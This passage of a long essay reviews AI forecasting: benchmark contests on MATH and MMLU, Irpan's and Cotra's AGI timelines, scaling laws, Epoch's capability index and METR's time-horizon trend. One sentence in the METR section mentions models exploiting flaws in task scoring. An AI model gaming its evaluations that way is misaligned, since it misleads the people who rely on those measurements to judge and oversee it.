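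| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Chinchilla, a general DeepMind language model |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | A video network fine-tuned on the dataset |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | An image classifier trained for this benchmark |

The forecasters had expected the progress made on MATH in less than a year to take almost four. Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. The video and adversarial-image results fell within their ranges, with video slightly ahead of the typical forecast and adversarial images behind it.

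If the 90% ranges had been sound and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been:

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05

But the results were not independent, because advances in language models tend to help with both MATH and MMLU. If those two forecasts always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least two misses in four would be about 11%. The two misses are therefore weaker evidence of general overconfidence than they appear, and the size of the MATH error is more informative than the number of misses.

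The forecasters had some excuses. The prize money averaged only about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software sometimes stopped people from entering a range as wide as they wanted. Google published Minerva on the last day that counted for the forecasts, which would have looked much better if it had come out a day later.

These excuses explain little of the error on MATH. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought better software might have corrected his MMLU forecast but very probably not his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score. The group had no software limits and gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3%, which Minerva reached in 2022.

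Most machine-learning researchers would probably have done no better than the Hypermind forecasters. Steinhardt had publicly expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress still. His view of his colleagues is only an impression, since few researchers had written down forecasts that anyone could check.

### The second year, and a tournament

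In July 2022, soon after the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, using a different method. Besides examining the trend on MATH, he listed changes that might improve a language model's score and estimated how much each could add. For example, he estimated that better prompts for step-by-step reasoning could add up to 10 points, and further training on more data around 5. He thought a total gain of about 14 points was easy to imagine.

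In June 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to write solutions in separate steps. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, from GPT-4 without fine-tuning for the test. Planned Obsolescence quotes Steinhardt's own assessment, which put the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle of what he had expected. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a site where anyone can make predictions, did slightly better.

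By August 2022 the Hypermind forecasters had updated their predictions to allow for the new MATH result, but they again missed badly on MMLU. Their typical MMLU forecast in July was 72.5%. Steinhardt called this too low at the time, because he calculated that simply combining the methods behind Chinchilla and Minerva would give 74.2%.

Steinhardt later estimated that about 11 points of the gain on MATH came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva, and about 8 from the fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions. He subtracted one point because GPT-4 had received less extra mathematical training. These are guesses, since OpenAI published few details about GPT-4, but they suggest that his better result came partly from thinking about the model that produced the score.

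The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also took place in 2022. Experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of forecasting other kinds of events, made predictions and then tried to change each other's minds. Their forecasts for MATH and MMLU were for 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt could not score them directly in 2023. Instead he looked at the Metaculus forecasts, which were made with another year of information, to see how likely they made a 2024 result above almost the entire range each group had given. If a group is well calibrated, results should be that high about 5% of the time.

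| Group | Chance of exceeding the group's 95th percentile: MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |

Comparing forecasts with each other is a poor substitute for waiting for the results, but the superforecasters' first attempt already had a clear problem. They had given only about a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently because they did not know that Minerva had just reached 50.3%. The experts knew this, or at least forecast as though they did, and after the discussions their median forecast for 2024 was 80%.

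Both groups greatly underestimated training costs. Planned Obsolescence reports that the groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. The experts had lowered their much higher initial estimates after talking to the superforecasters. The blog's author thought a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

Forecasts for related mathematical milestones also moved too little. After Minerva's release, the Metaculus forecast for when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad moved from about ten years away to about seven. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores three years after Minerva.

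### Do general models explain the misses?

The 2022 results seem at first to fit this explanation. The forecasters' two large errors were on benchmarks where general language models held the record. On the two image benchmarks, where researchers still trained a network specifically for each dataset, the forecasters were roughly right or slightly too optimistic. The AI Impacts surveys show a similar split between language and robotics.

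The details of Minerva make this less neat. Google started with PaLM, its general language model with 540 billion parameters, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Google's own measurements separate the effects:

| System | MATH score |
|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one answer per problem | 33.6% |
| Minerva, most common of many answers | 50.3% |

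PaLM without the mathematical training would have scored below the typical forecast of 12.7%. A newer version of GPT-3 reached about 19%, which would have beaten that forecast, but by much less than the mathematically trained model did. Most of the surprise came from Google's further training of the general model on mathematics and from its method of sampling many solutions and choosing the most common answer.

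General pretraining still mattered a lot. A version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored only about 14% with one answer per problem after Google gave it the same mathematical training. The extra training worked far better on a large model. Someone extending the MATH curve in 2021 could not easily have foreseen this, because nobody had yet combined a large model with this kind of training.

Steinhardt's contest can't separate generality from several other explanations. One is that scores on new benchmarks sometimes jump once people start working on them. The best score on LAMBADA, the test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release in 2016. This was well before GPT-2, so large general models could not have caused the jump.

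Another possible explanation is that forecasters in 2021 expected companies to invest much less than they did. Progress per dollar could then have matched their expectations or even fallen short of them. The tournament's low estimates of training costs make this plausible. But the two explanations overlap, because a company has more reason to pay for a huge training run if the resulting model will be useful for thousands of tasks.

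Some of the error also seems to have persisted after the shift to general systems. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's author forecast how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete half the time. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that the forecast already looked clearly too low by early March. The author had written about the earlier misses and knew that the leading systems were general, so ignorance of the shift cannot be the reason.

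A proper test would need advance forecasts for dozens of benchmarks. It would take benchmarks of similar age and difficulty and compare the forecast errors where a general model set the record with those where a specialised system did. With four benchmarks, two of them closely related, we can conclude only that general models probably contributed to the forecast errors on language. General models alone don't explain the MATH result.

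### Irpan's three forecasts

Irpan forecast a single, much larger event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. He chose this definition because it concerns the effect on society and leaves open how the system works. In 2024 he added that AI could meet this definition either by doing all the work of 95% of people or by doing 95% of everyone's work.

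Even so, it would be hard to tell when AI had met the definition. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* pointed out that machines already do much of the farm work people used to do, though a measure in dollars might not show it. One could instead require spending on computing to reach twenty times total wages, but the commenter doubted that this would happen even with strongly superhuman AI.

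Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, gave his forecast from 2015 alongside a new one. He revised it again in January 2024:

| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | not given | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | not given | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |

He warned readers in 2020 that the years came from "a gut feeling" and that his reasons for the change were more useful. The first reason was that machine learning had surprised him, in both directions, more often than he thought it should have, so he spread his forecast over a longer period.

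Irpan also disliked the shape of the 2015 forecast, which put 40 percentage points of probability between 2045 and 2050, or 8 points a year, compared with about 0.3 a year before then. The 2020 version was still uneven, as a reader noticed at the time, with about 0.7 points a year until 2035 and then 4 a year for a decade. In the 2024 version, the probability rises by about 1.6 to 2.5 points a year until 2070. The move from 2035 to 2028 therefore also made the forecast more even, though Irpan did not give that as a reason.

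His other reasons in 2020 were that researchers tend to judge a problem by how hard it is with their present tools, forgetting that the tools will improve, and that small improvements multiply. If ten separate parts of the work each get 1.26 times better, the overall gain is about tenfold (1.26¹⁰ ≈ 10).

He had also expected the need for labelled data to hold the field back. Two published formulas he compared implied that a model ten times larger would need 5 to 56 times as much data, and people would have to label all of it if training continued in the usual way. GPT-3 learned from web text that nobody had labelled for the purpose, which removed much of this obstacle for language.

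He therefore gave computing power more weight over time. In 2015 he guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from more computing power and half from better algorithms. By 2020 he had changed this to 65% and 35%, and by 2024 to 80% and 20%. He thought computing power grew faster than algorithms improved, because demand for hardware comes from consumers all over the world, while new ideas depend on the size of the research community.

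In 2024 Irpan explained why only the early dates had moved. Either scaling up existing methods would be enough to reach AGI, or it would eventually stop working and the field would need very different ideas. Evidence since 2020 had made the first possibility more likely, and in that case AGI might come soon. Nothing since 2020 had shortened the long wait he expected if scaling stopped working. Raising the chance that scaling is enough should also pull the middle date forward a little, so leaving it at exactly 2045 is hard to justify on this argument alone. But the numbers were based on gut feeling, so it would be a mistake to read much into that.

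### What he got wrong about techniques

In 2020 Irpan also judged that unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, had improved much faster than he expected, deep reinforcement learning slightly faster, and transfer learning more slowly. He counted the slow progress of transfer learning as a reason not to bring his dates forward any further.

But transfer learning is both a goal, learning a new task with less new data, and a set of techniques for reaching it. Methods such as PCGrad had made slow progress towards this goal, while GPT-3 was making rapid progress by predicting unlabelled text, which Irpan had listed under unsupervised learning. On his list, the bad news about transfer learning partly offset the good news about unsupervised learning. In language, however, the success of unsupervised learning made the slow progress of dedicated transfer methods mostly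 irrelevant.

Irpan had described a similar case. Computer-vision researchers once relied on SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of parts of an image. Neural networks that learned their own features replaced SIFT, and computer vision improved enormously while work on SIFT nearly stopped. A forecaster who watched only SIFT would have seen a field in decline. Forecasts by task go wrong in a related way, because they follow the work on one problem when the solution may come from elsewhere.

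His 2020 judgement was more reasonable for robotics, and he did worry that unsupervised learning might turn out to be much harder outside language.

He also wrongly thought it would be very difficult to give a next-word predictor like GPT-3 something like an intention to do what the user wanted. In 2024 he acknowledged that instruction tuning had proved good enough, writing, "I was wrong in how many ideas would be needed." Instruction tuning let a model more than a hundred times smaller outperform the untuned GPT-3.

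Irpan came closest to predicting the shift in a 2020 exercise that didn't extend any trend. He assumed that AGI would arrive soon and asked what would have to happen first. In his scenario, a company builds a useful product on a model at least as large as GPT-3, and revenue from the product pays for more hardware, which allows larger models. Researchers in different fields settle on the same few methods, and it becomes "unthinkable to train anything from scratch". He considered the scenario unlikely because so much had to go right.

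He wrote that by 2024 everything he had thought unlikely had come true. This is too generous as a description of all of machine learning, since many researchers still train their own small models. But his story matched what the leading companies did much more accurately than Drexler's collection of services or the slow curve for MATH. He had assumed the outcome and worked backwards, so the story was never evidence that AGI was near. Working backwards did make him consider how product sales, hardware and research methods might affect one another, which separate forecasts for each task or technique leave out.

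### After January 2024

Irpan has apparently not published new dates since. In August 2024 he repeated his "10% chance in 5 years" and said that people had called it crazy, some because it was too high and others because it was too low. He said he expected faster progress than the general public did, but slower progress than people working directly on the leading language models did.

In December of that year, Irpan (2024) discussed o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason for longer before answering. He was impressed by how much this might add. Earlier research on the board game Hex had found that 15 times more computing power during play could make up for 10 times less in training, and computing power during play costs far less. Irpan expected a much worse trade-off on messier problems but thought the approach was obviously worth trying. He gave no new dates for AGI. In January he had already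 named search, a related way of using more computing power to find an answer, as a possible source of progress, so o1 may not have surprised him enough to change his earlier dates.

Irpan's *Ten Years Later* lists the posts he published over the following months, up to July 2025. Judging by their titles, none is a new forecast, and most are about puzzles, games and a My Little Pony convention.

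## 2020 to 2026: forecasts made from general ability

Irpan gave computing power more weight each time he revised his dates, but he never calculated how much of it AGI would take. Other forecasters have tried to calculate this. Because a general model's scores tend to rise together, forecasters can also predict a single quantity, such as how long a task the model can complete, and infer from it what the model will do in many areas. This works only if the quantity follows a steady trend and forecasters can work out beforehand how performance on each task depends on it. The trend has been fairly steady since 2020, and more of the arguments have been about how task performance depends on the quantity.

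### Predicting the loss

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its developers add parameters, text and computing power. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure that GPT-2's creators reported, so lower is better. The best-known formula for it comes from the DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla in 2022:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

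*N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of pieces of text it trains on. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can remove that unpredictability. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion pieces of text, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 ≈ 2.00. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion pieces, which gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94. The comparison is rough because the two models used different text, but it shows why DeepMind thought companies had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, later refitted the formula and kept its form but got different constants.

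Developers can fit such a curve to small models and predict the loss of a large one before they pay to train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss this way, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

The formula predicts a model's loss, but not which abilities will improve, which matters more to users. When loss falls from 2.00 to 1.94, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 7.0, but the model might have become better at arithmetic or only at guessing surnames. The formula also leaves out what developers do after pretraining and how much computing power the model uses while it answers, both of which mattered a great deal to Minerva's score on MATH.

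### Did abilities appear suddenly?

The paper by Wei and colleagues cited earlier is mainly about this gap between loss and task performance. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3's arithmetic is a typical case. If such jumps are real, the loss could fall smoothly for years and forecasters still wouldn't know what the next model could do.

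Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Suppose a task has ten steps, a mistake in any of them spoils the answer, and mistakes are independent. The chance of a fully correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per step | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
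| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model's accuracy on each step of a ten-step task rises steadily from 80% to 95%, its score for getting every step right rises from 11% to 60%, and the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92% of the sudden jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, occurred under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the improvement became gradual. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

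Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They accepted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, but doubted that it fully explained the jumps, since some occurred on classification tasks with no intermediate steps. The reply's explanation partly meets this objection, because multiple-choice scoring also gives a model no credit for nearly preferring the right option.

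Schaeffer and his co-authors were probably right about most of the jumps, but their finding is less helpful to forecasters than it sounds. Someone who needs all ten steps of a task gets little use from a model that usually manages nine, so the model's usefulness still jumps even if its skill improves gradually. To predict that jump, a forecaster has to know the steps and how accurate current models are at each. That is feasible for long addition, but nobody has a list of the steps for running a research project.

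### Cotra's forecast from computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to get around the problem by skipping individual tasks altogether. Her report, usually called *Bio Anchors*, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that could do most of the work of scientists, and when a company would be able to afford it. She used the human brain as a guide to how large the model would have to be. The amount of training was harder to estimate:

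training computation = (computation per second of experience) × (seconds per training example) × (number of examples)

The middle term is the horizon length, which is roughly how long a model has to act before its performance can be scored. In text prediction this is about a second, since the model predicts the next word and the training program checks it at once. But if a model could learn to manage year-long projects only by attempting them, every training example would contain a year of experience.

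Take round numbers of 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹³ examples, chosen only for illustration:

| Horizon length | Operations needed for training |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 10²⁹ |
| 1,000 seconds | 10³² |
| 1 year | about 3 × 10³⁶ |

Training GPT-3 had taken roughly 10²³ floating-point operations. The estimates in the table differ by more than seven powers of ten, depending on how well training generalises. If practice at predicting short stretches of text carries over to long tasks, the first row is about right. Cotra didn't know whether it would, so she spread her probability over short, medium and long horizons. She gave transformative AI about a 15% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by around 2050.

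In 2022 she raised the 2036 figure to 35% and brought the 50% date forward to 2040, mainly because she now thought models needed to learn less. She still had not seen much evidence that they could learn long, complicated skills with little training. But a model that automated most AI research would speed up everything after it, so she no longer required it to do the other sciences as well. Programming also seemed to suit short-horizon training, because there is so much code to learn from and most of the reasoning behind it is visible in the code. She made a smaller correction for the price of computing power, which in 2020 had cost little more than a tenth of what she had assumed.

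Cotra's forecast now looks too slow to most people who follow the subject, and they disagree about why. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the slow forecast mostly to her estimate of growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. She had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch's data it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective computing power by about 600 and the second by about 140,000.

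Most of the error was in algorithms, which made training about three times more efficient each year when Cotra had expected a gain of about 30%. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that researchers could match a 2012 result with 44 times less computation by 2019. She assumed that progress towards a general model would be even slower, because researchers find it easier to improve a narrow benchmark that they can optimise directly, but it was faster. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that image classification was an easy task for which researchers had already found the simple savings, while advancing the frontier of AI was hard and left much more room for improvement. Either way, the forecast about general models went wrong partly because its best evidence came from a single-task benchmark.

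The essay also plays down the dispute over horizons, on the grounds that the extreme assumptions cancel out in the average. They do in Cotra's average, but that doesn't help anyone who finds one of the extremes convincing. At 3.6-fold growth, a horizon of 1,000 seconds instead of one second delays the forecast by 5.4 years, and a horizon of a year delays it by 13.5 years. At 10.7-fold growth, the delays are smaller but still large, at 2.9 and 7.3 years.

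A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, blames the method. Averaging several estimates reduces error if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing. But one of Cotra's estimates was the computation done by all the animals in evolutionary history, more than 90% of them nematode worms by her count, and the reply takes this as a sign that the process generating the estimates was no longer connected to the question. It adds that letting models reason for longer before they answer, as o1 does, changed the relation between training and ability that Cotra had relied on. One commenter disagreed, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

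The defence relies on hindsight. John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got AGI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current opinion, but that agreement doesn't test the forecast. The computing power needed for AGI was always the hardest part of the calculation, and it remains as uncertain as it was in 2020.

### One number for many benchmarks

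Epoch's own index starts from benchmark scores and doesn't need to assume anything about brains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. Older benchmarks are too easy for new models, and new ones are so hard that older models all score near zero. Their solution was to give each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and to suppose that

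score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The score is 50% when ability equals difficulty and levels off near 0% and 100%. A large slope means that the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, so that scores shoot up once models reach that level. The same formula rearranged gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *a*(*C* − *D*)

which allows one benchmark to calibrate another. Ho and colleagues fix the scale with WinoGrande, a test of common sense about pronouns, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65, so their predicted scores on WinoGrande are 83% and 93%. The test barely separates them.

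Suppose GPT-4 scores 6% on a harder benchmark and GPT-5 scores 61%. The left-hand side of the rearranged formula is then −2.75 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for GPT-5. Dividing the difference of 3.20 by the 1.05 difference in their abilities gives a slope of about 3, and the difficulty is 2.5. If a new model then scores 80% on the harder benchmark, its ability must be about 2.96. We can then predict, without running the test, that it would score about 95% on WinoGrande.

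With real data the equations don't agree exactly, so Ho and colleagues found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. One number per model fits quite well, accounting for 71% of the variation in scores on an average benchmark with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. This is some of the best evidence that "general ability" describes something real, since a model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others.

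The prediction errors also follow a pattern. Anthropic's recent Claude models did better than predicted at fixing real software and worse at locating places from pictures, while Google's Gemini models did well on the pictures. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies are training for different things. They also warn that the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them. The index is built only from benchmarks, 38 in all, so it can't show whether they share a skill that ordinary work does not need.

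The best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. On the rescaled index that Epoch now publishes, GPT-5 stood at 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, so progress has continued at about the pace Epoch has measured since 2024. But few people have any intuition for what 167 means. To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues convert it into the length of task a model can complete:

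horizon in minutes = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This gives a length of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Ability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

### How long a task a model can complete

These lengths come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. They then let a model try each task and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

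*p*(success) = 1 / (1 + 2.718^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 0.6, the model has a 77% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on a 16-hour one. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, so a model with a 4-hour horizon might finish a 4-hour task in ten minutes.

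Task length plausibly matters because each step is another chance to make a fatal mistake. A model that makes one on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If its developers halve the error rate, it has the same chance of completing 138. Steady gains in reliability can therefore produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists how METR's estimates have grown:

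| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

When METR introduced the measure in 2025, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks and new testing software, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates by METR and others are mostly closer to four months.

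METR's estimate of the doubling time is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, including on tasks that no person in the sample completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them up or down by a factor of 2.3. This is expected with exponential growth, because making every horizon twice as long leaves the doubling time the same. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to better programmers, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

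In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin doubts that the chart measures anything of substance. He objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are unlike real work. METR's own paper lists many of the differences: software can score every task automatically, no other people or programs are involved, and a single mistake rarely ruins the whole task. The reanalysis partly answers the first objection but does not address the second.

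By early 2026, METR was also running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In June, METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, and METR did not consider them robust.

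A simple calculation shows how a range that wide can arise. Suppose a test's longest tasks are 20 tasks that take eight hours each. With *b* at 0.6, a model that completes 12 of them has a horizon of about 13 hours, while one that completes 19 has a horizon of 240 hours. Only seven tasks separate the two results, so how an analyst counts doubtful attempts, such as those in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, can change the estimate greatly. Both horizons are also longer than any task in the test, so they depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve beyond eight hours.

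Longer tasks would help with this, and METR added some in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. At some point, the idea of how long a task takes a human also becomes doubtful. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would be odd to call it a seven-year task, because nearly every mathematician who tried it failed.

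### From one model to earlier dates

The case for shorter timelines starts with the economics of general models. A company that trains a better general model makes progress on many tasks at once and can recover the cost from customers in every field, so it can justify investing far more than it would for any single task. New uses also need less labelled data, so adapting AI to thousands of narrow jobs need not take decades.

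*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written on gwern.net for GPT-3's second anniversary in 2022, reports that whole subfields had "basically died off" because a larger standard model had made much of their work unnecessary. These included changing the style of a text and automatically searching for better network designs. The essay's predictions, annotated later, have a decent but uneven record. It wrongly predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to release powerful models. It also expected models to go on learning after release as a natural result of scale, but a later note concedes that nobody uses this in practice.

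Generality also makes milestones more likely to arrive together, which by itself widens a forecast in both directions. Suppose AGI requires ten kinds of work, and there is a 50% chance for each that AI can do it by 2035. If the ten are independent, the chance that AI can do all of them by then is about 0.1%. If they all depend on one underlying ability, the chance is 50%, about five hundred times higher. But the chance that AI can do none of them rises by the same amount, and the expected number stays at five. To conclude that AGI will come soon, one also needs evidence that the underlying ability is growing fast.

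The trends from Epoch and METR supply some of that evidence. Newer and more contested evidence comes from METR's November 2026 report on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded abilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these questions closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

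If this is right, general models shorten timelines in a way that specialised models could not, because general models are also good at AI research. But Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge the most important step. The doubling also relies on a capability index like Epoch's, and therefore on benchmarks.

### A gain that comes only once?

The change from specialised to general models could have greatly improved AI's abilities without speeding up progress for long. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, points out that developers of language models could draw on decades of free text from the internet, but no comparable record exists of people using computers, let alone doing physical work. He also expects training computation, which has been growing more than fourfold a year, to stop growing at that rate by about 2030 because of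 limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that companies can spend on it. After that, he expects the yearly chance of AGI to drop sharply. In Cotra's 2022 forecast, the yearly chance also falls, from 3.75 percentage points in the late 2030s to 1 point in the 2040s, for much the same reason.

Reinforcement learning may be another such gain. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that horizons have recently grown tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes much of this growth to companies spending more on this kind of training. A company that devotes 1% of its training budget to reinforcement learning can multiply that spending by ten and raise its total costs by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the budget, another tenfold increase multiplies total costs by 5.5. The post therefore predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Horizons would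 grow from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in 2.2 years at the faster rate and 4.7 years at the slower one.

The expected slowdown has repeatedly failed to arrive. Training on freely available text produced GPT-3 and GPT-4, and reinforcement learning took over as further gains from text were becoming more expensive. If METR's report on Anthropic holds up, progress in 2026 has been faster than before. But a series of one-off gains can look just like a steady trend as long as researchers keep finding new ones, and extrapolating the trend assumes that they will. That assumption is reasonable for a couple of years but is much weaker support for a forecast about the 2030s.

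### Good at what a program can check

Models' abilities are uneven, even if one number describes them well on average. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that time horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks, and possibly more than 100 times longer. The author had expected a factor of four. At 20 times, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite might complete some programming projects that would take a person 240 hours.

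Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relying on MIT Technology Review, describes several tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff reportedly considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and dependable signal of success, which programmers can provide for code and mathematics but not for the choice of a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and said the models' weakness on them did not surprise him.

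This is a problem for anyone who uses METR's chart to predict when AGI will arrive. If horizons can differ by a factor of 20 within software, no single task length describes what a model can do, and the trend line for tasks that require judgement may be far below the one for code. Nobody has measured the slope of the judgement line over several years.

Supporters of short timelines have a good answer, though it applies only to AI research, much of which consists of programming and experiments with measurable results. Redwood Research's author cited models' unexpected strength on easily checked tasks as a reason to predict faster progress in 2026, because it makes AI more useful to AI researchers at a lower level of general ability. Models with uneven abilities might then help build more even ones, depending partly on how much of the remaining work needs the judgement they lack.

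### Tests and work

Patel expected longer timelines mainly because of his own experience with language models. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast, which are short tasks involving only language, and he rated the results 5 out of 10. He attributed the limited use of AI in large companies to the models' inability to learn on the job, rather than to slow-moving managers. People are useful mainly because they learn this way, he argued, whereas a model forgets at the end of a session whatever it had picked up about his preferences. He compared using one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing notes for the next. He thought that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

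Greenblatt, replying to the essay, agreed that learning on the job matters but thought people and models differed in it only by degree. He argued that models can, like people, adjust after something goes well or badly, through reinforcement learning. They need many more examples and are worse at judging their own work, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He also thought that in software, models usually failed for other reasons, such as getting confused. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures agreed with most of the essay but disagreed about speed. He expects that once AI automates programming, it will accelerate the research that would solve the problem.

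Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of their own AI use show far shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart implies. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on the chart had predicted, so the gap was widening. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can score those. Lee makes a similar point about ordinary workplaces, where it may be unclear what needs doing and people can disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

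The data cover only four months at one company. The people who give work to AI also choose harder tasks as the models improve, which could make real progress look slow. Still, the data are closer to what most people mean by AGI than any benchmark is, and they are hard to reconcile with METR's finding at Anthropic. Both could be right if AI speeds up research by doing many short, checkable pieces of it while people handle the rest.

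Some of the gap between test results and usefulness comes from slow adoption rather than limited ability. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and guesses that AI will take 10, since it has spread faster so far. Forecasts of AI's abilities and forecasts of its economic effects may therefore differ by a decade, even if the forecasters agree about the models.

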